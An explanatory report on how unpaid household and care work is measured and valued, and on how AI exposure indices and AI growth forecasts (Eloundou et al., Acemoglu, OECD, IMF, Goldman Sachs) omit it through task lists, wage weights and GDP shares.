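# How AI exposure measures and growth forecasts treat unpaid care and household work

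## What is unpaid work, and how is it counted?

Unpaid work is housework and care that people do without pay, for their own household or for others. It includes cooking, laundry, bathing a baby and driving a parent to the doctor. The US population spends about as many hours on it as on paid work. Most economic statistics leave it out, and so do the measures economists use to judge how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect work. An exposure index estimates, for each paid occupation, what share of its tasks AI could do or speed up by a stated amount. Many growth forecasts then weight those shares by wages or by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces. An hour of cooking at home has no occupation or wage and is not counted in GDP, so it has no weight in the index or in these forecasts.

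How much that omission matters depends partly on how much unpaid work there is. To measure it, statisticians have to decide what counts as work, how to record it when no one is paid for it, and what monetary value to give it.

### The third-party criterion

Under the usual test, which the economist Margaret Reid proposed in 1934, an activity is work if you could in principle pay someone else to do it for you, and leisure or personal care otherwise. *Time-use and economic activity* (2025), a discussion paper from Britain's Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence, still starts from Reid's "3rd person" definition of production, but argues that economists also need a better account of consumption.

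Cooking at home counts as unpaid work because a restaurant or private cook could be paid to do it instead. Sleeping and exercising don't count, because nobody else can do them for you.

Gardening for pleasure is a more awkward case. It counts as unpaid work under this test because you could hire a gardener, and whether you enjoy it doesn't matter. The American Time Use Survey (ATUS), the main US source on how people spend their days, likewise classifies lawn and garden care as a household activity, along with cleaning.

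Playing with a child is even harder to classify. A babysitter can build a tower of blocks, so it is work on Reid's short version, and ATUS codes it as childcare. But the definition in the United Nations' guidance on valuing household work also requires that the hired person be able to do the job "without changing their utility to the members of the household". For both child and parent, an hour with a sitter is probably not the same as an hour together. Under the UN definition, part of the hour is work and part is company, and time diaries don't separate the two.

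Two official bodies treat commuting differently, although both ask whether a person could pay someone else to do the activity. The United Nations' *Measuring well-being*, a late draft of a chapter for the 2025 international accounting rules, allows statisticians to count the time people spend transporting themselves, whatever the trip is for, if they could have paid for transport. Benjamin Bridgman of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles GDP, leaves out commuting and leisure travel in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics* (2026), on the ground that nobody can delegate them. Both readings make sense, because a taxi driver can take over the driving but the passenger still has to make the journey. The choice affects the totals, since transport makes up 16% of the value that Bridgman assigns to household production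 (the goods and services that unpaid work yields) even without commuting.

### The production boundary

An activity can pass Reid's test and still be left out of GDP. National accountants use a separate line, the production boundary, to decide what counts. Countries follow a common rulebook for drawing it, the System of National Accounts (SNA).

A family dinner shows where the line falls (the prices here are invented). If the family eats out for $40, GDP includes the whole $40. If it buys $10 of ingredients and cooks them, GDP includes the $10. The missing part is the cook's hour and the wear on the stove. Bridgman puts these back by treating the household as a firm that sells services to itself at no profit. The value of the dinner is then

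RK + WL + PM

where K is the stock of durable goods such as stoves and R the price of using them, L is hours of labour and W the wage, and M is materials at price P. With $2 for the stove, one hour of cooking at $18 and $10 of ingredients, the home dinner is worth $30, of which $20 is new to the accounts.

So GDP rises by $30 when the family switches from cooking to eating out, even though it eats the same number of dinners. Shifts like this are one reason US GDP grew faster between 1965 and 2020 than a measure that includes household work, averaging 6.3% a year in current dollars against 6.1%. These figures come from a government report cited in *$6 trillion a year in unpaid labor isn't counted in GDP* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

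GDP includes some production that nobody is paid for. According to the OECD's *Including unpaid household activities*, it counts the crops that subsistence farmers grow and eat themselves and the housing that owner-occupiers in effect rent to themselves, along with the work of paid domestic staff. It excludes unpaid meal preparation, childcare, cleaning and repairs, as well as volunteering. So a farmer who grows and cooks a potato for dinner adds to GDP only by growing it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis gives a practical reason for leaving household services out: there are no transactions to track, and countries lacked reliable data on how people spend their time when they agreed the rules. The United States began collecting such data annually only in 2003.

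The 2025 revision of the SNA keeps the same boundary. The draft chapter calls the omission of unpaid household services a "significant limitation" for anyone who uses GDP to measure well-being, and describes how a country can build extended accounts alongside the main ones. In those accounts, groceries count as an input to home cooking instead of final consumption, and a refrigerator counts as an investment.

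It is debatable how strongly the revision recommends extended accounts. *Time-use and economic activity* interprets it as recommending them, with prices taken from comparable market goods. The draft chapter makes no direct recommendation about which accounts a country should compile, but says that countries that do compile them should follow its methods so that results stay comparable. It does recommend that accounts of unpaid household services show women and men separately.

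### Time-use diaries

Because housework generates no record of payment, statisticians measure it by asking people how they spent a day. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) describes how this works in the United States. The agency draws households that have just finished the monthly labour-force survey, picks one person aged 15 or over in each, and assigns that person a single day of the week to report on. The day after the assigned day, an interviewer telephones and goes through the 24 hours from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. in order, asking what the person did, for how long, where, and with whom. The agency oversamples weekends by assigning a quarter of the sample to Saturday and a quarter to Sunday.

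Afterwards coders give every activity a six-digit number, two digits for each of three tiers. The top tier has 17 major categories. One of them is Household Activities, which contains Housework, which in turn contains Interior Cleaning. For 2025 the bureau's *Time spent in detailed primary activities* gives these averages:

| Tier | Category | Men (hours per day) | Women (hours per day) | Everyone (hours per day) |
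|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Household Activities | 1.58 | 2.38 | 1.99 |
| 2 | Housework | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Interior Cleaning | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

These averages look small because they include people who did none of the activity that day. For example, 23% of people cleaned on their diary day, and those who did spent an average of 1.39 hours on it.

The 2025 results of the American Time Use Survey (ATUS) rest on only about 6,100 interviews and include no diaries for September 30 to November 11 because of a federal shutdown. A more important limitation for unpaid work is that the survey records only the main activity when people do two things at once. The exception is care of children under 13, which interviewers ask about in a follow-up question. ATUS therefore captures some supervisory care (being responsible for a child or dependent adult while doing something else) but misses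 the rest.

A diary also doesn't record how people felt during their activities. The bureau added a Well-Being Module to the survey in 2010, 2012, 2013 and 2021 to collect this. Interviewers asked about three randomly chosen activities from each person's diary. For each one, the person rated how happy, sad, tired, stressed and in pain they had felt, and how meaningful the activity had been, on a scale from 0 to 6. Researchers can use these ratings to compare the experience of ironing with that of feeding a toddler. Reid's test treats both as work, but someone might gladly hand over the ironing and pay to keep the hour with the toddler.

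### Replacement cost and opportunity cost

Statisticians need a wage to put a monetary value on hours of unpaid work, such as the ten hours a daughter spends in a week helping her elderly father wash, dress and eat.

Replacement cost values those hours at the pay of someone hired to do them. *Economic Value of Family Caregiving Reaches $1 Trillion Dollars Annually* (2026), from AARP, an American organisation for older people, gives the value of an hour of family care by state, from $14.12 in Louisiana to $27.05 in Washington. At those rates, the ten hours are worth about $141 in Louisiana and $271 in Washington.

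The opportunity cost method values the same hours at what the daughter could have earned in that time. A quarter of American full-time workers earned $840 a week or less in 2025. If she earns $840 for a 40-hour week, she gives up $21 an hour, or $210 for the ten hours. If she is a lawyer who bills $100 an hour, the ten hours are valued at $1,000, although her father receives the same care.

The main objection to opportunity cost as a measure of output is that the value of a clean kitchen should not depend on the salary of whoever cleaned it. There is also no obvious figure for a retired person, or for an employee who could not have worked more paid hours. However, opportunity cost is the more natural choice for measuring what the carer gives up.

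Replacement cost has problems too. It assumes that the hired worker would take as long as the family member, but a professional cleaner may well be faster and a paid carer may do the job less attentively. If the market underpays carers and cleaners, the estimate undervalues the same work done by family. The estimate also depends on whose wage is used. A generalist approach prices every hour at a housekeeper's rate, while a specialist approach prices cooking at a cook's rate and childcare at a childcare worker's. Economists at Bard College took a specialist approach to childcare, valuing hours of it at the wages of childcare workers and pre-kindergarten teachers, according to *"Women's work" could soon be officially measured in government data* (Axios, 2024).

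Official statistics tend to use replacement cost because it fits how the rest of GDP is measured. The draft UN chapter calls for the same valuation concepts that accountants already apply to non-market production. It also describes the output approach, which avoids choosing a wage. Statisticians count the meals or hours of childcare and value them at market prices for similar services. This requires data on how many meals households cook, but time-use surveys record how long people spend cooking them.

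### How large it is

The newest official US figures come from *Unpaid Household Work* (2026), published in September by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. It values this work at no less than $5.6 to $6.0 trillion in 2024, equal to 19.2% to 20.2% of GDP. On a typical day, 87% of people did some unpaid household work, for an average of 3.72 hours worth around $70, or roughly $19 an hour.

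Bridgman's figure for the same year is 16%. It is lower only because it is a share of extended output, meaning GDP plus the estimated value of household production. As a share of ordinary GDP, it is about 19%, and the household entries in Bridgman's table for 2024 add up to $5.6 trillion. The two estimates match, which is reassuring about the arithmetic, but they aren't independent because both take their hours from ATUS.

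Household production is a larger share of consumption than of GDP, because households produce only services for their own use, whereas GDP also includes investment and government services. When Bridgman adds household production to consumption, it makes up 30% of the total. It accounts for about two-thirds of the consumption of food services and accommodation, and 16% of the consumption of education, health and social services.

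Meals are the largest component of household production by value added, at 24%. Housework follows at 19%, household management (which here includes gardening) at 18%, transport at 16%, childcare at 12%, shopping at 9% and care of adults at 3%.

The estimates for care are much less certain than the total. Bridgman's entries for child and adult care come to about $0.8 trillion. GAO's estimate for caregiving is $1.1 to $1.4 trillion, even without supervisory childcare, probably because the two apply different wages to an hour of care. AARP values family caregiving alone at $1 trillion a year, while all adult care is only 3% of Bridgman's total, or less than $200 billion.

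Much of that last gap probably comes from different definitions of care. AARP counts the hours that caregivers report giving, an average of 27 a week. ATUS coders always file cooking under household activities, even when the cook says the meal was for a particular member of the household. If a man spends his afternoon making soft food for his bedridden wife, the survey records the time as cooking, not care. The total for unpaid work is the same either way, but the diaries understate how much of it is care.

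Women do more of this work than men, and how much more depends on the statistic. GAO reports that women make up 54% of the people who do unpaid household work, against 51% of the population. That is a headcount, and it understates the difference, because most men do at least something on a given day. The 2025 diaries show the hours:

| Activity | Men (hours per day) | Women (hours per day) |
|---|---|---|
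| Household activities | 1.58 | 2.38 |
| Care of household members | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Care of people in other households | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Total of these | 2.08 | 3.15 |
| Paid work, job search and commuting | 3.82 | 2.84 |

Women spend about an hour a day more than men on housework and care, and men spend about an hour more on paid work. Both work close to six hours a day in total, on an average that includes weekends, students and pensioners. But a measure that counts only paid work, the last row of the table, covers almost two-thirds of men's work and less than half of women's.

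Worldwide estimates are older and rougher. In 2018 the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, estimated that people do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care and domestic work every day, equivalent to two billion people working full-time, and that women do just over three-quarters of it. The agency valued all this work at $11 trillion a year, or 9% of world GDP. That share is less than half the American one, partly because the agency valued the hours at the minimum wage. A higher wage would raise the share in proportion.

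## How are AI exposure indices built, and where does unpaid work drop out?

To build most AI exposure indices, researchers take a list of the tasks that make up each job, judge whether AI could do or speed up each task, and combine the judgements into a score for each occupation. To get a figure for the whole economy, they weight each occupation by how many people work in it or how much they earn. Unpaid work is missing from both the lists and the weights, so adding it to the lists alone would not bring it into the total.

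Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) set the pattern that later indices adapt in *GPTs are GPTs*. Most of them worked at OpenAI, and they wanted to know how much of American work large language models could speed up. The models they considered are now several generations old, but Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) point out in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that economists still use the 2023 scores in employment studies from 2026.

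### The task list

Eloundou and colleagues took their tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each paid occupation. Their version had 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. One task listed for kindergarten teachers is to involve parent volunteers and older students in children's play. The database therefore covers the teacher's work organising the parents, but not the hours the parents spend playing, because being a parent volunteer isn't a paid occupation.

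Other indices use different task lists that also leave out unpaid care and household work. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) builds the current index of the International Labour Organization (ILO) on the international classification of occupations, which contains 3,265 tasks, and refines it with a Polish classification that has 29,753. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) builds the Generative AI Susceptibility Index (GAISI) for Britain from surveys in which people in paid work rate how important up to 44 activities are in their jobs.

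A lot of housework appears on these lists under paid jobs. The international classification has entries for cleaners, cooks, childcare workers and home care aides, which together cover most household chores. But no occupation combines those chores the way a family does, for example by doing the laundry, helping with homework and sorting out a parent's medication in one afternoon.

### The labels

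For each task, Eloundou and colleagues asked whether access to a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality. The possible answers were:

- **E0, no exposure.** The model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse. Changing a nappy would fall here.
- **E1, direct exposure.** A chatbot alone could halve the time, as it might for a letter to a child's school.
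- **E2, exposure through added software.** A chatbot alone could not halve the time, but software built on top of it could. An example might be ordering groceries according to what is in the fridge.

The household examples are illustrations, since the raters saw only tasks from paid jobs. Human annotators and GPT-4, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time, both labelled the tasks, and their scores for whole occupations were similar. A separate label, E3, covered tasks that need image recognition, and the analysis merged it with E2.

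The question does not depend on pay, so a researcher could ask it about housework, much as others have done with the older automation scores of the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne. But the answer would depend on several details of the method.

Exposure indices differ in how much time AI must save on a task for it to count as exposed. If a recipe assistant takes 20 minutes off an hour of cooking, that saving of a third counts as exposure under GAISI's 25% threshold but not under the 50% threshold used by Eloundou and colleagues.

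A task also counts as exposed only if quality stays equal, which Eloundou and colleagues define as a third party, typically whoever receives the output, not noticing or caring that a language model helped. This test works well for an invoice. But a child may notice, and mind, if a chatbot tells the bedtime story, and then the task is labeled E0 (no exposure) however much time the parent saves. The United Nations' definition of household work raises the same problem because it requires that a hired replacement leave the family no worse off.

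For the ILO index, Gmyrek and colleagues surveyed 1,640 employed people in Poland online and asked each to score tasks from their own broad occupational group, from 0 (no potential for automation with generative AI) to 100 (full potential). Removing low-quality responses left 52,558 scores for 2,861 tasks. Experts then reviewed a sample of the scores, and an AI model extended the results to the remaining tasks. The survey also asked whether respondents did a similar task "in your current job". An accountant who irons shirts at home would not have rated ironing, and a full-time carer without a job would not have taken part.

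These indices also cover only generative AI, which produces text, images and code. Mouchel and colleagues updated the 2023 labels for an assistant that can browse the web and use office software but has no physical sensors or moving parts. Mainly physical tasks get E0. Low scores for cleaning, or for bathing someone, therefore don't measure what robots might do.

Even with the same tasks and instructions, exposure scores depend on which AI model gives them. Henseke and colleagues had nine models rate the same 1,100 combinations of task and occupation. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38% across models. The models ranked the jobs much more consistently, with pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. If researchers added housework to such an index, housework's rank would be more reliable than its score.

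### From labels to an occupation score

To combine the labels, Eloundou and colleagues count an E1 task as 1, an E2 task as 0.5 and an E0 task as 0. They give tasks that O\*NET marks as core to an occupation twice the weight of supplemental ones. Take an invented job with four core tasks and two supplemental tasks. One core task is E1, one core task and one supplemental task are E2, and the rest are E0. The exposure of the job is

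(2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) / (4 × 2 + 2 × 1) = 3.5 / 10 = 0.35

The value of 0.5 for E2 is a judgement about how much credit to give to software that may not exist yet. Using that value and the 2023 labels, Mouchel and colleagues find that 36.2 million American workers are in occupations with exposure above 0.5. The number falls to 5.5 million if E2 is set to 0 and rises to 74.1 million if it is set to 1. The exposure of household planning would probably also depend on this value, because an assistant that runs a family's shopping and appointments needs access to its calendar, accounts and cupboards.

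Researchers also need to know how much each task matters within a job, but their data on this are weak. Gmyrek and colleagues weight all tasks equally because their classifications don't record how often workers do them. Mouchel and colleagues estimate each task's share of time from workers' answers about how often they do it, and GAISI uses the importance ratings from the British surveys. Unpaid work would be easier to weight than most jobs, since time-use diaries record how many minutes people spend on each activity.

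### Employment and wage weights

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. Researchers calculate such figures by multiplying occupation scores by the number of workers in each occupation, using official employment data, which include no homemakers or family carers.

The daughter in the previous section, who spends ten hours a week caring for her father, shows what this does. Suppose that she spends eight of those hours washing, dressing and feeding him and two on notes, forms and appointments, and that a chatbot could halve the time for the paperwork but not for the rest. Her exposure is 0.2, weighting by time. If a home care agency sends an aide to do the same ten hours, the aide's exposure is also 0.2. But the weights differ:

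| Who does the ten hours | Exposure | Weight by paid hours | Weight by wages at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aide from an agency | 0.2 | 10 | $200 |
| Daughter | 0.2 | 0 | $0 |

The two of them have four exposed hours between them, and the weighted index includes only the aide's two.

If the father hires the aide himself, the Bureau of Labor Statistics would leave the aide out of its occupational employment figures, because it collects them from businesses and other organisations, not from private households. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their data mainly cover documented employees in the formal economy who are not self-employed. Their weights therefore miss some paid care too.

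Researchers also use wages to check the finished index. Eloundou and colleagues compared exposure with pay and found that better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed. Henseke and colleagues tested whether pay and job adverts had changed in exposed occupations since ChatGPT came out. The pay gap between more and less exposed occupations had narrowed, but this began before ChatGPT. The fall in adverts for exposed occupations disappeared once they allowed for how easily people could do the jobs from home. They conclude that neither test identifies an effect of AI.

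Researchers can't run either test on unpaid work, because it has no wages or vacancies. An equivalent test would be to check whether people spend less time on an exposed chore after they start using AI, which requires time-use diaries.

### Indices of actual use

Exposure scores estimate what AI could do, while usage measures track what people do with it. The two main usage measures also start from paid jobs, even though people can use chatbots for unpaid work at home.

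Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an Economic Index of how people use Claude. Mouchel and colleagues describe how Anthropic's researchers turn this index into a measure of AI use in each occupation. The researchers match work-related conversations, and traffic from software that calls Claude directly, to O\*NET tasks. A task scores above zero only if it has at least 100 observations, about one in 40,000, and an exposure of at least 0.5 under the 2023 labels. The score is then multiplied by a factor between 0.5 and 1, which is higher when Claude does the task than when it helps a person do it.

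Suppose a woman asks Claude to plan a week of meals for her diabetic father. The measure leaves the conversation out if the company's system classes it as personal. If a hospital dietitian asks for the same plan, the conversation can count towards a dietitian's tasks. The filter based on the 2023 labels also affects hands-on work. If raters decided then that a language model couldn't speed up a task, the measure gives it zero no matter how many people now use Claude for it. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match had a score above zero.

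Using this measure to adjust an exposure index can lower the scores of the jobs most like housework. Mouchel and colleagues rebuilt the 2023 index with newer models and evidence, and fitted it to the Claude data. Mean exposure fell from 0.18 to 0.09 among the lowest-paid fifth of workers and from 0.50 to 0.42 among the highest-paid fifth. They found that the fitting moved exposure towards better-paid work. They warn that it also ties an index to the users of one platform, so they publish a version without the adjustment as well.

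In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers directly about their use of generative AI. Each round of the survey covers about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64. Employed respondents name their occupation and see its ten most important activities according to O\*NET. They tick the ones they do regularly, then those for which they use generative AI. The adoption rate for a task is the share who use AI for it among the people who do it. Across four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026, no task had a rate above 70%. Rates were lowest in personal service occupations and in tasks that involve manual activity or direct contact with people or equipment.

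This method would be the easiest to extend to unpaid work because its adoption rate doesn't use wages and the survey already reaches adults without jobs. Respondents with no occupation currently don't see a list of tasks, but researchers would only need to show everyone a list of household activities and ask, for example, whether people who cook use AI for it.

Bick and colleagues also found a problem that could lead researchers using chat data to count unpaid work under paid occupations. The software that sorts conversations into tasks relies on the text, usually without information about the user's job. It put more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this task. A parent editing a letter to a landlord produces much the same text as an office worker editing one to a client, so the parent's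 conversation would count as office work unless a filter for personal use caught it.

### Domestic workers and family helpers

Paid domestic workers do much the same tasks as unpaid family members, so their scores are a rough guide to how housework might score. On the ILO's scale from 0 to 1, domestic cleaners score 0.14, childcare workers 0.19, domestic housekeepers 0.20 and home-based personal care workers 0.25. The average across occupations is 0.29, and data entry clerks score highest, at 0.70. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which applies GAISI to workers across Europe, also puts food preparation assistants among the least exposed.

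People who work unpaid in a family business are a different case from people who cook and care at home. Official labour statistics often count the former as employed. In the United States, someone who works without pay for at least 15 hours a week in a family shop or farm has a job in the main labour-force survey. If she spends the same hours cooking for the family, she does not. The indices treat the two groups of workers as follows:

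| Index | Source of weights or sample | Paid domestic workers | Unpaid helpers in a family business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | Mainly US employers | Tasks labelled, but no weight if a household employs them directly | No weight |
| ILO index (Gmyrek and colleagues) | Labour-force surveys | Scored and weighted | Weighted if the survey counts them as employed |
| GAISI (Henseke and colleagues) | British people in paid work | Included | Excluded |
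| Anthropic's measure | Use of Claude | Included if their use passes the filters | Same, since a chat needn't reveal whether the user earns a wage |
| Bick and colleagues | Employed US adults | Included | Probably included from 15 hours a week |

None of the five indices covers housework and care at home. The ILO index comes closest because it scores subsistence farmers (0.12 to 0.13) and people who collect water and firewood (0.09), and families in poorer countries often do this work for themselves. The weight those scores get depends on whether a country's labour-force survey counts such people as employed.

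### What including unpaid work does to the average

It would be natural to assume that leaving out unpaid work makes AI's reach look too small. For the average, the opposite is more likely. Take a toy economy with 60 hours of paid work at an exposure of 0.5 and 40 hours of unpaid work at 0.1. An index of paid work gives 0.5. Including all work gives

(60 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.1) / 100 = 34 / 100 = 0.34

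Average exposure falls by about a third, but the number of exposed hours rises from 30 to 34. A paid-only index therefore overstates the share of all work that AI could speed up and understates the number of hours. If about 56% of work hours were paid, as in the 2025 US diaries, the average would be 0.32.

Whether including unpaid work raises or lowers the average depends on the score it is given. If that score were 0.7, the average in the toy economy would rise to 0.58. A score that high looks unlikely for generative AI, given the ILO's figures for cleaners and carers, although household paperwork might reach it.

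If unpaid work is less exposed to AI than paid work, counting it lowers average exposure more for women than for men, because more of women's work is unpaid. In the 2025 US diaries, men average 3.82 hours of paid work and 2.08 hours of unpaid work a day, while women average 2.84 and 3.15. Suppose paid work has an exposure of 0.5 and unpaid work 0.1 for everyone. Exposure across all work is then 0.36 for men and 0.29 for women, and women's paid work would need an exposure of about 0.65 to close the gap. Women's jobs do tend to be more exposed. In high-income countries, 9.6% of employed women are in the ILO's highest exposure category, against 3.5% of employed men. Without exposure scores for unpaid work, it is impossible to tell whether this is enough to offset the difference in hours.

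### When the labour-market defence works

Researchers built these indices to study jobs, and unpaid housework has no employer who might cut staff and no wage that might fall. Eloundou and colleagues aimed to estimate effects on the US labour market, and Gmyrek and colleagues want to help governments, employers and unions prepare for changes at work.

For those purposes the defence is convincing, and including unpaid work could do harm. Take a data entry clerk who works 40 hours a week at an exposure of 0.70 and does 25 hours of housework at 0.14. Her average across all 65 hours is 0.48, which would take her out of the ILO's highest category, which starts at 0.6, although her job would be no safer. A government deciding whom to retrain should use the 0.70. If researchers do score unpaid work, it makes sense to report it separately from the paid figure, as national accountants do when they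 publish extended accounts alongside GDP.

The defence doesn't cover every use of the indices. When Eloundou and colleagues write that language models could speed up about 15% of "all worker tasks", they are describing paid work, and the wording is accurate. But the index can't show that language models could speed up about 15% of all the work Americans do, or whether AI will save more time for women or for men.

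When AI changes unpaid work, it can also affect the labour market. If the daughter went part-time to look after her father, a tool that cut her caring hours might let her return to full-time work, but the exposure score of her job would stay the same. If families cooked at home more often because an assistant planned their meals, restaurants might need fewer cooks. The ILO's score for cooks, 0.18, reflects only what AI can do in a professional kitchen. The size of these effects is an empirical question, but an index of paid tasks can't capture them, even if jobs are the only concern.

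The defence is weakest when economists use exposure scores to predict how much better off a country will be, rather than to study jobs. Time saved on unpaid work can make people better off even if no wage or job changes.

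## Do forecasts of AI's effect on growth count work done at home?

The best-known forecasts of AI's effect on growth don't count unpaid work done at home. Most use the same formula, which multiplies the share of GDP spent on tasks AI can help with by the average saving on those tasks. Unpaid housework isn't part of GDP, so it adds nothing to the result. Whether this makes the forecasts wrong depends on whether changes at home affect the paid economy and on what readers take the forecasts to mean.

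### Hulten's theorem

The formula goes back to the economist Charles Hulten, who showed in 1978 how to add up productivity gains in separate industries into a gain for the whole economy. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied a version of it to tasks:

productivity gain ≈ GDP share of the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and AI cuts its cost by 10%. That frees 0.2% of the economy's resources, such as people and computers, to produce something else, so output rises by about 0.2%.

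The theorem is an approximation for small changes in an economy where prices reflect costs. If AI made bookkeeping almost free, its share of spending would shrink, and multiplying the old share by the saving would give the wrong answer. Forecasters who want to allow for such shifts build models in which prices and spending adjust.

Home cooking has no share of GDP, so the calculation gives 0 × 10% = 0. The theorem would work just as well with a broader total, such as extended output, which includes household production. Home cooking's share of that total would be about 4% on Bridgman's figures.

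### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu's estimate was the first well-known use of this formula for AI. It has three inputs, which he took from other researchers' work:

- **Exposed tasks.** Using the labels that Eloundou and colleagues gave to O\*NET tasks, and weighting by wages, he put about 20% of the US economy's tasks within reach of AI.
- **Tasks worth automating.** A study of computer vision suggested that firms would find it profitable to automate only 23% of exposed tasks within ten years. That leaves 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6% of the economy.
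- **Cost saving.** Early experiments with AI tools pointed to an average saving of 27% on labour costs. Since labour is only a little over half of the cost of these tasks, the total saving is about 14.4%.

The gain in TFP is therefore 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66% over ten years, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and check, and he expected smaller savings on harder ones. Allowing for that, he got 0.53%.

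The first input excludes unpaid work, as the exposure indices do. The other two inputs wouldn't apply to a home either. A firm decides whether a tool is worth buying by comparing its price with the wages it saves. A father planning the week's meals saves no wages, and he may be using a free chatbot. An estimate for households would need its own figures for what people adopt and how much time they save.

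The labels date from 2023 and the experiments are about as old. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so 0.66% may well be too low for the paid economy, but better models wouldn't change the zero for housework.

### The newer forecasts

*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) keeps Acemoglu's formula and adds a term for how quickly firms adopt AI. The estimate comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon puts 40% of labour income within AI's reach, twice Acemoglu's share, mainly because he includes tasks that AI could do 50% to 90% of, which Acemoglu leaves out. With savings on labour costs that start at 25% and grow to 40%, he projects that TFP and GDP will be 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075.

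Arnon also comes closest to including AI use at home. One chart compares the use of generative AI outside work with the spread of home computers, the internet and smartphones. In the second half of 2024, 33.7% of American adults used generative AI outside work, and 26.4% of workers used it at work. But the adoption rate in the formula covers only tasks that are profitable to automate, and the chart doesn't affect the result.

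In *AI Meets Trade*, written for the OECD, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) estimated each industry's productivity gain by multiplying a 30% saving on affected tasks by the share of the industry's tasks that are exposed to AI and by the expected rise in the share of firms using AI. If half of an industry's tasks are exposed and adoption rises by 35 percentage points, its productivity goes up by 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.35, or about 5%, over ten years. They treat the whole 30% as a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), whereas Acemoglu first multiplies his 27% by labour's share of costs. Leaving out that step roughly doubles their result.

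They then put the industry gains into a model of world trade. In their central scenario, AI adds 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in real income per head, depending on the country. An earlier OECD paper, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 points to annual labour productivity growth in the G7 countries most exposed to it.

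*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), by economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), models AI's effect on growth by region. AI enters the model as a rise in total factor productivity, which is larger in regions with more exposed work, better preparation and easier access to the technology, according to a column from RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. The growth effect in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. In the optimistic case, world GDP is nearly 4% higher after ten years.

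Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, has the highest estimate of the five. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023), in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, judged 13 of O\*NET's 39 types of work activity to be open to AI. They ruled out automation in jobs where workers spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical labour. They concluded that AI could do a quarter of US work tasks, and that widespread adoption would add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for ten years. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) still puts the share at a quarter, measured in work hours, and Fortune (2026) reports that the bank's baseline is a 15% rise in labour productivity.

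| Forecast | Source of tasks | Weights | Output measured and result | Household production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | O\*NET, with the 2023 labels | Wages | US TFP, +0.66% in ten years | None |
| Arnon (Penn Wharton) | O\*NET, with the 2023 labels | Wages | US TFP and GDP, +1.5% by 2035 | None, though a chart shows AI use outside work |
| Filippucci and colleagues (OECD) | O\*NET, with the 2023 labels | Employment within industries, value added between them | Real income per head, +0.1 to 0.95 points a year | None |
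| Cerutti and colleagues (IMF) | An exposure level for each region | Exposure scaled by preparation and access | World GDP, nearly +4% in ten years (optimistic case) | None: AI enters as TFP |
| Hatzius and colleagues (Goldman Sachs) | O\*NET work activities | Employment | US labour productivity, just under +1.5 points a year for ten years | None |

The results are not directly comparable, since labour productivity normally rises faster than TFP. Even so, the highest is about twenty times the lowest, and all five leave out household production.

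More detailed models of single countries also start from paid work. Lennox and Dixon (2026) divide the Australian economy into 45 industries and 97 occupations and find that generative AI raises real GDP by 29.8% in the long run. Occupations perform the tasks in their model, so it leaves out any task that belongs to no occupation.

### Growth models that include time at home

Economists have known for decades how to include unpaid work in a model. In a 1965 paper, Gary Becker treated households as choosing how to divide their time between paid work, household work and leisure. A simple version has two equations:

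total time = paid work + housework + leisure

home output = A × hours of housework

A is the productivity of an hour of housework. A washing machine raises A, and so does a chatbot that plans meals well.

Suppose a couple spends 20 hours a week making 20 meals, and AI raises A by 10%. They could make the same 20 meals in about 18 hours, and GDP would rise only if they spent some of the time saved on paid work. Or they could keep cooking for 20 hours, make 22 meals, and eat out two fewer times, which would lower GDP because restaurants would lose two sales. A rise in A can therefore raise GDP, lower it, or leave it unchanged, although the couple is better off in each case.

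Few models of AI include a term for productivity in household work. Blank and Schubert (2026) come closest in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*. They use a time-allocation model to interpret changes in people's internet browsing, and infer large productivity gains from generative AI at home. They do not aim to forecast GDP.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a growth model in which young adults choose how many children to have, and each child takes up some of their time. Firms use AI as a form of capital that can replace workers in some tasks but raises wages overall. Higher wages increase both the pay a parent gives up by staying home with a baby and what the family can afford. AI therefore affects childcare through parents' pay and doesn't reduce the time it takes.

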